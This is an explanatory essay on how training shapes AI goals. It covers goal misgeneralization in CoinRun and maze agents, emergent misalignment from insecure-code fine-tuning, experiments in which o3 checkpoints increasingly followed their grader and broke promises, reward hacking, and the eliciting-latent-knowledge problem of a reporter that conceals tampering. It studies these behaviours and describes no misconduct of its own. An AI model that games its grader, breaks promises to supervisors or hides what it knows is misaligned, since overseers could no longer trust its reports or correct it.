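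Experiments could also test the dispute about goal slots. Researchers could try to find the part of a capable model that represents its goal and replace the contents. If the model then pursued the new goal just as competently in unfamiliar situations, that would be evidence for separable goals. If the change only made its behaviour incoherent, it would be much harder to defend the picture of a planner with a slot for almost any goal.

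## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

A trained system can end up with the wrong goal without planning ahead or deceiving its developers, as a schemer would have to. Researchers have watched this happen in small agents that play video games. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, a delivery robot that crosses ice smoothly but delivers to the wrong house has misgeneralized its goal, whereas one that falls over on the ice has lost its skills.

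### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal. Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns a reward.

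Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In every level the coin sat at the far right, next to a wall, so reaching the coin and going right earned exactly the same reward. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This happened with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting parameters.

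An agent that ignores the coin will still often collect it by accident. In a replication called *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent.

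The agents might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times and went through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

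*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent had not learned to detect coins, because nothing in training required it to, and it never weighed getting the coin against reaching the end of the level.

### A few varied levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more reduced it further. At 2%, the agents had only a tiny incentive to learn to seek the coin. If an agent that always goes right collects a randomly placed coin a little over half the time, it loses less than 1% of the available reward when 2% of levels have such coins.

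Variety helped less in a second experiment, where an agent playing a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because cheese near the corner is also near where the agent was already going, while a coin in the middle of a level clearly separates the two goals.

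*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the training data did contain some evidence about the right goal. An agent on a grid gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one each time a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. They then tested it in episodes of 200 steps. In these longer episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields afterward, at the expense of apples.

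The agent's behaviour fell between the intended goal, "collect shields while there are monsters", and the most mistaken one, "always prefer shields". An agent trained in 100-step episodes had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, and it behaved almost identically to one trained in the full 200-step episodes.

Developers may not know which situations to add to training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their largest expected shortfall from the best achievable reward, instead of maximizing average reward as standard training does. An agent can neglect rare situations without lowering its average reward much, but under the proposed objective those situations count fully if the agent does badly in them. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not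 when it approximately minimizes the largest expected shortfall. In grid worlds, existing methods based on minimizing this shortfall were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

### What underdetermination explains about the coin

Countless rules fitted the original CoinRun levels, including "reach the coin", "go right", "go to the wall" and many that would produce absurd behaviour on other levels. The agent could therefore learn the wrong rule and still do well. The researchers needed different levels because more of the same kind would have rewarded all these rules equally.

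Underdetermination does not explain why the agents went right. Many rules fit their training, and they settled on one that is easy to describe. When the coin was moved in 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, the agents learned to go for the coin. Underdetermination does not predict this either, because countless bad rules also fit the changed training set, such as "go to the coin on these 2,000 levels and go right on all others". Specifying which 2,000 levels takes about 14,000 bits, so any strong simplicity bias would count heavily against this rule.

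Langosco and colleagues attribute the outcome mostly to inductive bias. They expect agents to learn substitute goals that rely on features that are easy for the network to learn, or that the agent achieves more often than the real goal. In a third game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had been a good predictor of reward during training, and the agent had to pick up a key before it could open a chest.

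Adding examples can also fail to rule out other simple goals. An agent that has learned to chase a moving coin might be chasing anything round, or anything yellow. Langosco and colleagues tested this kind of ambiguity by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time.

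In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that this apparent preference for colour over shape depended on which colour channel an agent had learned to use. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. Each agent received images as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent could find a yellow line using either one. When the researchers offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. On a black background, 100 agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, although some had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the red and green lines accounted for about half of the variation in how often it preferred the gem to the red line. A person listing the goals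 the agent might have learned would probably not have included "things that are bright in the green channel".

### Different behaviour from the same training data

Those 100 agents differed only in their random seeds, so chance can decide which compatible hypothesis a network learns. In the original CoinRun experiment, by contrast, the agents reliably learned the same one. In another test, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found that only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained only a few agents would almost certainly have missed it.

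Two earlier papers had shown the effect of chance in training outside games. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and saw the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting parameters of a small final layer. On ordinary test sentences, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

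McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the variation was in one of the six main types of test example, and the copies behaved fairly consistently on the other five.

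D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in image recognition, medical imaging and language. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier with different random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones.

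The models in both papers are small and old by today's standards, and later work has made the results look less haphazard. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that McCoy's 100 copies fall into two groups, which occupy separate low-loss regions of parameter space. One group makes some use of grammar, and the other relies on shared words. So chance mostly affected which of two recognizable strategies a copy learned.

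Chance may also matter less in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five seeds for each size. Late in training, the larger models with different seeds grew more alike, while the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start. For rare words, the models were less alike after training than before it. These comparisons used ordinary text, on which McCoy's copies also agreed, so they don't show whether larger models would agree in unfamiliar situations.

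### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

If the data and the network determine which compatible hypothesis the network learns, researchers should be able to predict it. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) showed how much the data matter. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front fitted all the training questions, and so did moving the main auxiliary. The two rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

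The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and the researchers varied which ones. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle like the one in the unicorn sentence, the models failed to learn the correct rule on all 50 seeds. When all the copied statements had such a clause, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. Copying gives no direct evidence about how to form a question, so the copied statements must have changed which rule was easier to learn. With a mixture of statements, the results varied by seed. Some runs wavered between rules throughout training, and the stable ones followed one rule or the other completely.

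Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked inside networks for signs of how they would behave on unseen data. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could get every training string right by checking either that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. On strings where the two rules disagree, most models behaved much as one rule or the other would predict. Those with a single layer never learned nesting. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, pushed two-layer models towards nesting but one- and three-layer models towards counting, so which rule was "simplest" depended on the network.

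On new strings, a third cluster of models used only the first bracket, a rule that gets a quarter of the training strings wrong. The models did not use this rule on familiar strings, and Li and colleagues suspect it was left over from early in training. A model's attention patterns, which show which brackets it drew on, often predicted the rule it would follow on new strings, even though the researchers measured these patterns only on familiar strings.

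In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, many of them on one target and then another. They then tested which object each agent preferred in 276 pairs. The agents' preferences were mostly consistent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of its other pairs, which object it would reach more often.

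In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and an agent chooses between two objects by the same Bradley–Terry rule that developers assume for human annotators. Training raises the target's value to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features in proportion to their salience to the network. Suppose the level is 6, shape is twice as salient as colour, and every feature starts at zero. Training on red crosses then gives "red" a value of 2 and "cross" a value of 4. If the next target is a red ring, its colour already gives it a value of 2, so training adds the remaining 4 by giving 1.33 to "red" and 2.67 to "ring".

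| Object | Value after training on red crosses | Value after further training on red rings |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 6 | 7.33 |
| Red ring | 2 | 6 |
| Blue cross | 4 | 4 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 2.67 |

This agent would choose a blue cross over a blue ring 79% of the time, even though it was most recently trained on rings. Brown and Young saw both effects in real agents. Early goals persisted, and a familiar feature in the new target limited how much value the unfamiliar one gained. In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained on a single target, it still predicted the preferences of those trained on two.

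A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so it is hard to tell how often chance would have changed the result. Their agents were guided more by shape than by colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the reverse with different networks and mazes. A ranking of features measured in one setting may therefore be wrong in another.

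### "Many ways to perform well in training"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that an AI will not end up wanting what its developers trained it to do. The book's website explains that this is because there are many ways to perform well in training. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks, bright colours or, most likely, a mixture of many such things. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same site, similarly argues that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good future for people.

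The barn example supports the claim that such failures are possible, and the experiments with coins and keys show that they happen. The book also claims that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. To justify this, it would need to show how likely the possible preferences are, as well as list them.

Critics object, much as Belrose and Pope did to the counting argument for schemers, that the same reasoning would rule out much of what deep learning already does. For example, chatbots trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. In CoinRun, when the coin was moved in a few training levels, a vast number of bad rules still fitted the training data, but the agents learned the intended one.

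Defenders of the argument reply that they don't weight all rules equally, and that even among simple generalizations that score well in training, the unintended ones vastly outnumber the intended one. This is a better argument, and the yellow gem illustrates it, since "yellow things" and "lines" were both simple. But this version is a claim about a network's inductive bias, which nobody has measured for the goals of a highly capable AI. When researchers measured it in small agents, they found that a few well-chosen examples could shift it substantially.

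The defenders have a stronger point about which examples developers can supply. Adding levels with the coin in other places to the training fixed the problem in CoinRun. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no one can train an AI on the situation that matters most, in which it is powerful enough to succeed if it tries to kill everyone. Its training would then resemble that of the original CoinRun agent, which only saw levels with the coin at the end.

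Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject this sharp division between before and after. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that AIs will pass through many intermediate levels of power, as companies do, and that developers can find and fix problems along the way. This seems right about problems that show up at those levels, but it doesn't help with a goal that leads to the same behaviour as the intended one at every level except the last.

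Their main objection is that the case cannot be tested. They write that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent AIs but none about earlier systems. They compare the case to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Many possible motives for sharing food are not generous, but without specific evidence the suspicion is implausible.

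The cookie hypothesis is implausible because people's prior comes from long experience with colleagues, including ones who could easily have poisoned them but didn't. Experience with AI is much shorter and includes no system that could have taken over. One reader correctly replied to the essay that a logical argument about a future system can be sound before there is any direct evidence. However, the barn argument needs an empirical premise about what training favours.

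Part of the case can be tested now. Yudkowsky and Soares write that there will be no "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers intend and the preferences an AI develops. Brown and Young's model is evidence against a general version of this claim, because it uses a few dozen numbers to predict agents' preferences from their training. However, the agents that tracked a single colour channel are evidence for the claim, since nobody intended this behaviour and it took hundreds of training runs to work out. Both results come from systems that do not understand their own training.

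*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes the concern about alien motives seriously. It argues that such motives are dangerous in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but that developers don't need to build AIs like that. A barn-painting AI that mostly likes bright colours would be a much smaller problem if it had no plans beyond painting the barn.

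## How language models generalise from narrow training

The agents in the game experiments started from random parameters, so their goals came entirely from the levels they played. Developers of language models first pretrain a model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, then adjust it with smaller sets of examples or with rewards. This later training is often consistent with both a narrow lesson and a broad one. A model trained to write code with security holes could learn only to do that, or it could learn to act against the people it works for. Pretraining strongly influences which lesson the model learns.

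### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained existing models a little further) on examples in which an assistant answers with insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models learned to write insecure code and also began to behave in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialized in code.

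Two controls help explain the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code was not enough to produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not have it either when the user in the examples wanted the code for teaching, so exposure to security holes can't be the whole explanation.

The teaching control changes which hypotheses fit the data. The table compares three things a model might learn.

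| What the model might learn | Insecure code nobody asked for | Insecure code requested for teaching | Secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users what they need | does not fit | fits | fits |
| Write insecure code but be helpful otherwise | fits | fits | does not fit |
| Act against users | fits | fits | does not fit |

Before fine-tuning, a chatbot already behaves roughly as the first row describes. It can fit the teaching examples without changing its general behaviour, but fitting the original examples requires some change.

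Insecure code is much stronger evidence of malice when nobody asked for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a helpful programmer leaves a security hole in 1 of every 20 programs and a malicious programmer in 1 of every 2. Each unrequested hole is then ten times as probable if the programmer is malicious, and six in a row multiply the odds of malice by a million. If a client has asked for insecure code to show a class, both programmers will nearly always supply it, so even thousands of examples barely change the odds.

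Fine-tuning resembles working out who wrote the training examples, though only loosely. A programmer who writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful could produce the original examples exactly as often as a malicious one, so the examples don't change the relative probability of these two hypotheses. If a model learns from them to be harmful in general, its inductive bias must have favoured that generalisation.

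### Why a model might learn the broad lesson

According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, later work by Soligo and colleagues found that a generally misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower loss on narrow harmful data than a narrowly misaligned one. Training will therefore tend to find the general solution unless something else prevents this. The narrow solution also fits the data, so a list of the solutions that fit could not have predicted the result.

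One explanation is that models learn about kinds of people in pretraining. In human writing, a character who secretly sabotages a client's software in one scene is often dishonest in others, so a model that predicts such text well has to represent this kind of character. Fine-tuning can then fit the insecure code by making that representation more active. To learn only to write insecure code, the model would also have to learn a condition that confines the behaviour to code.

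The same post lists two findings that support this explanation. First, researchers found evidence that models adopt misaligned personas during fine-tuning, along with "persona vectors" that can reduce the effect. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Second, researchers broke this internal activity into separate features and found an "evil persona" feature that was strongly active in the misaligned models.

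Pretraining acts like the description language in the oatmeal example, where "yes up to 100 and no afterwards" was a long description until the language had the word "yo" for it. Defining "a person who means harm" in a programming language might take pages, but a model trained on millions of stories already has something like a word for it.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes emergent misalignment as narrow fine-tuning eroding a model's safety training. Erosion alone doesn't explain why the effect largely disappears when the training data includes requests for insecure code for teaching, since the same code should erode safety training about as much either way. But the erosion account is compatible with one based on the model's character if safety training mainly keeps the model in a helpful character, and training on unrequested security holes pushes it out of that character.

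Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found that training models to stop refusing requests in specific domains, including cybersecurity, can also cause emergent misalignment. This training removed a safeguard, whereas training on insecure code teaches the model to produce flawed work.

There is some dispute about how broad the effect is. If a model trained on bad medical advice gives bad financial advice, it has generalised only a little, because both are answers to people who want guidance. A model trained on code has to generalise much further to become hostile in conversation. The evidence so far seems stronger for the closer kind of generalisation, so calling the effect "broad" can exaggerate it. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* makes a related criticism of how researchers measure the effect, and distinguishes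 between levels of generalisation.

### When the grader and the developer agree

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores a language model's answers may be another model or a program that runs tests on them. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the rules "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behaviour and therefore the same score.

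In CoinRun, moving the coin gave an advantage to agents that had learned the intended goal. Developers can't get the same effect here by adding tasks on which they and the grader disagree, because the grader still assigns the reward. A model that correctly predicts its grader never loses reward by following it, so the data can at best be neutral between following the grader and doing what the developers intend. Whenever the grader makes a mistake, following it earns more reward.

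In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell the two rules apart after training. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information that the model has absorbed and that can affect its behaviour.

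*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the group's summary, gives an example of the behaviour. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered "4".

An example like this is poor evidence about how common reward-seeking is. A capable model may disbelieve what it reads in a prompt, or recognize the prompt as a test and choose the answer it expects the testers to want. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated one such conflict as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. The researchers therefore taught the model the information by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what each party preferred but not how any AI behaved, because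 the model might otherwise have been imitating the AIs described in them.

The first version of the experiment failed because it changed only one belief at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European Union law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns of a grader's preference may infer that users share it, and follow it for their sake.

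The final version makes the parties disagree. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers feature f, such as single quotation marks in code, and another party prefers the opposite. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f).

A model that ignores both parties scores zero, and one that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points. A general tendency to use single quotation marks raises both rates, so its effect on the score largely cancels out.

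### The drift towards the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions of preference, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

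On average, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with the users, the leadership or the law. The gap changed comparatively little for pairs that didn't include the grader. This is evidence against later versions simply being better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened the other gaps too. The trend was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main sets of tasks.

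Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish its work without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
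|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version thus followed the grader in both directions, and was very honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In that condition, it would have scored well on an ordinary honesty test. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report to regulators.

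To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the measure identified that party. It always did on short Python problems. For example, a copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users. The measure did worse with a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. They think the training was too weak to overcome a preference for the grader that gpt-oss-120b already had. If so, a change in the gap during training is better evidence than its size at any one time.

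They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to "reward-hack", meaning to get a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The results fit Redwood's view of how strongly each model had learned to reward-hack.

Earlier studies cited by Højmark and colleagues found that training on open reward hacking can also make models misbehave on unfamiliar prompts. Inoculation prompting partly remedies this, though some unwanted generalization can remain. During training, the developers add an instruction that asks for the hack, so a model that hacks is doing what it was told. This resembles the teaching control in the insecure-code experiment.

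As Turner pointed out, a network trained with rewards need not have reward as its goal, and this experiment doesn't show what o3's ultimate goal was. The definition of reward-seeking covers both models that pursue a high score for its own sake (Carlsmith's reward seekers) and models that pursue it to protect some other goal (his schemers). But the results show that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behaviour depend more on its grader, even when no developer intends this.

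Such dependence may be hard to remove through training. If developers penalize a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, it may learn only that this grader penalizes broken promises. In an earlier project, some of the same researchers found that training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

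Researchers have begun to describe this kind of drift with mathematics from evolutionary biology. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers a standard method, GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose a fraction π of the answers show some behaviour, and their average advantage over the group is Ā, measured in standard deviations. Each batch of training then adds

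Δθ = κη × π × Ā

to the behaviour's log-weight, a number that rises as the behaviour becomes more likely. The constant κη depends on the training recipe.

If answers with the behaviour score g standard deviations more than answers without it, their advantage over the whole group is only (1 − π)g, because the group's average includes them. The push is therefore proportional to

g × π × (1 − π).

Training reinforces a behaviour found in half of the answers about 25 times as strongly as one found in 1% of them, even if both are equally well rewarded. The number of batches a rare behaviour needs to reach half of all answers is roughly proportional to 1 / (g × π₀), where g is its advantage and π₀ is its starting share. A behaviour that starts out one-tenth as common as another therefore needs about ten times the advantage to spread as fast.

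*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes the same tendency as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The group uses these models to study how pretraining and early fine-tuning affect later reinforcement learning. The Beam report found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but some behaviours become much more or less common during training. Combining a behaviour's starting share with its advantage under the reward gave more accurate predictions.

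A trait can spread even if the grader never looks at it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the change in an average trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In a simplified form for training, it is

change in average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident. The grader gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones, regardless of how confident they sound. If 60% of the confident answers and 40% of the hesitant ones are correct, the average reward is 0.5, and the covariance between confidence and reward is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If answers carry over to the next round in proportion to their reward, the share of confident ones rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

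The paper simulated this with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the answers, not on the trait. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with the reward and less common when it was negatively correlated.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it across several models and training set-ups. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model and a hypothesis about one such pressure: more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

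A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 training episodes, split evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 10,000 episodes if there are ten environments, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. A strategy such as "work out what the grader checks, and do that" can earn reward in all 100,000 episodes in either case, because it works in every environment.

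The general strategy may start out much rarer than the tricks. If it is 50 times rarer than each trick but has the same advantage whenever it appears, it needs about 50 times as many episodes to spread, because the time a behaviour takes to spread is roughly proportional to 1/π₀, where π₀ is its initial probability. With ten environments, the general strategy gets only ten times as many episodes as each trick, so the tricks spread first, and it takes more than 50 environments to reverse the order. If the general strategy were 100 times rarer, the developer would need about 100 environments for it to spread first.

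The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. Enough variety in the training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate, however rare it is at the start. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

Varied training helped in CoinRun because the unintended rule was narrow. By the same reasoning, it should eliminate narrow tricks in language models, but it does not protect against an unintended strategy that is itself general.

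"Do what the developer wants" is also a general strategy, however, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over it. Which strategy spreads depends on how common each is at the start and how much more reward one earns. The two earn the same if the grader never makes mistakes, but if it disagrees with the developers on 2% of tasks, reward-seeking has a small advantage that lasts for the whole run. A reward-seeker would lose some or all of this advantage if it often misjudged the grader or used much of its reasoning on predicting the grader.

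There are also more than two general strategies. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A model with one of these motivations could behave identically in training.

### What pretraining supplies

In this account, the number of bad goals that fit the training data affects the result only indirectly, because training can reinforce only what the model does. If a pattern of reasoning would occur once in a trillion answers, a run that samples a billion answers has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing it. But a billion such patterns that all led to well-rewarded behaviour would together make up 0.1% of the answers. The number of goals that lead to scheming could therefore matter, but only through their combined share of answers before reinforcement learning starts, which mostly results from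 earlier training. Researchers can estimate that share by sampling a model's answers, at least when it writes out its reasoning.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes a model by its "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the model that influence what it does and can gain or lose influence in training. Patterns are more useful than possible goals for describing a model, because a pattern either affects a given answer or doesn't.

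After pretraining, a uniform prior over goals is a very poor guide to what further training will produce. Training a language model on a small set of examples tends to strengthen something it has already learned from human writing, rather than move it to an arbitrary point in the space of possible behaviours. This is a reason to doubt arguments that predict a strange, inhuman goal on the grounds that there are so many such goals.

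A bias towards familiar human patterns doesn't guarantee a good result, though. Human writing is full of liars, saboteurs, and people who study for the exam instead of the subject, and the bias makes these patterns easier to learn too. In the insecure-code experiment, training strengthened a harmful pattern. The people who built the dataset could have predicted this only by knowing what tends to accompany insecure code in the model's pretraining text.

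The same bias can also spread good behaviour. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction broadly improved results on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, using only 100 training steps of 512 answers each. The model improved in domains left out of the training and became more resistant to prompts that told it to play a harmful character. Results with other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training scenarios were not good enough for those models, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

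## Training a model to report what it knows

Good training can teach a model a great deal without making it report what it knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger language models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest. If people reward answers that look true to them, a model can earn reward by telling them what they already believe.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary AI to describe the problem. The AI guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI picks actions whose footage they would rate highly.

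Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would appear to show the diamond in place, but the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage correctly without inferring that someone would tamper with the camera. Latent knowledge is information like this that a model uses but does not output.

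The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, and two very different reporters would match all of those answers. An honest reporter translates the predictor's information into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that.

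| Scene | Used in training? | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | yes | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | yes | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it after clumsy, visible tampering | yes | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could detect | no | "no" | "yes" |

These two reporters disagree about where a diamond is, so one of them is wrong, whereas the competing explanations of a person's values agreed about everything the person would ever do.

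Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the training answers contain no mistakes. Any predictable mistakes would favour the human simulator because it would copy them, just as a grader's mistakes favour a reward-seeking model.

### Why simplicity may favour the wrong reporter

A simplicity bias seems at first to favor the honest reporter, because it only has to find the human concepts in the predictor's calculations, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the vault.

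But the size of the translation depends on the predictor, while the human simulator's size depends only on people. If the predictor represents the room as a set of objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents the room as atoms, or in a way people wouldn't recognize as concepts, the translation could be very long. In an example with made-up lengths, a prior that halves a reporter's weight for each extra bit favors the translation at first, but favors the human simulator once the predictor is alien enough.

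| How the predictor represents the room | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 600 bits | 1,000 bits | 2⁴⁰⁰ to 1 for the honest reporter |
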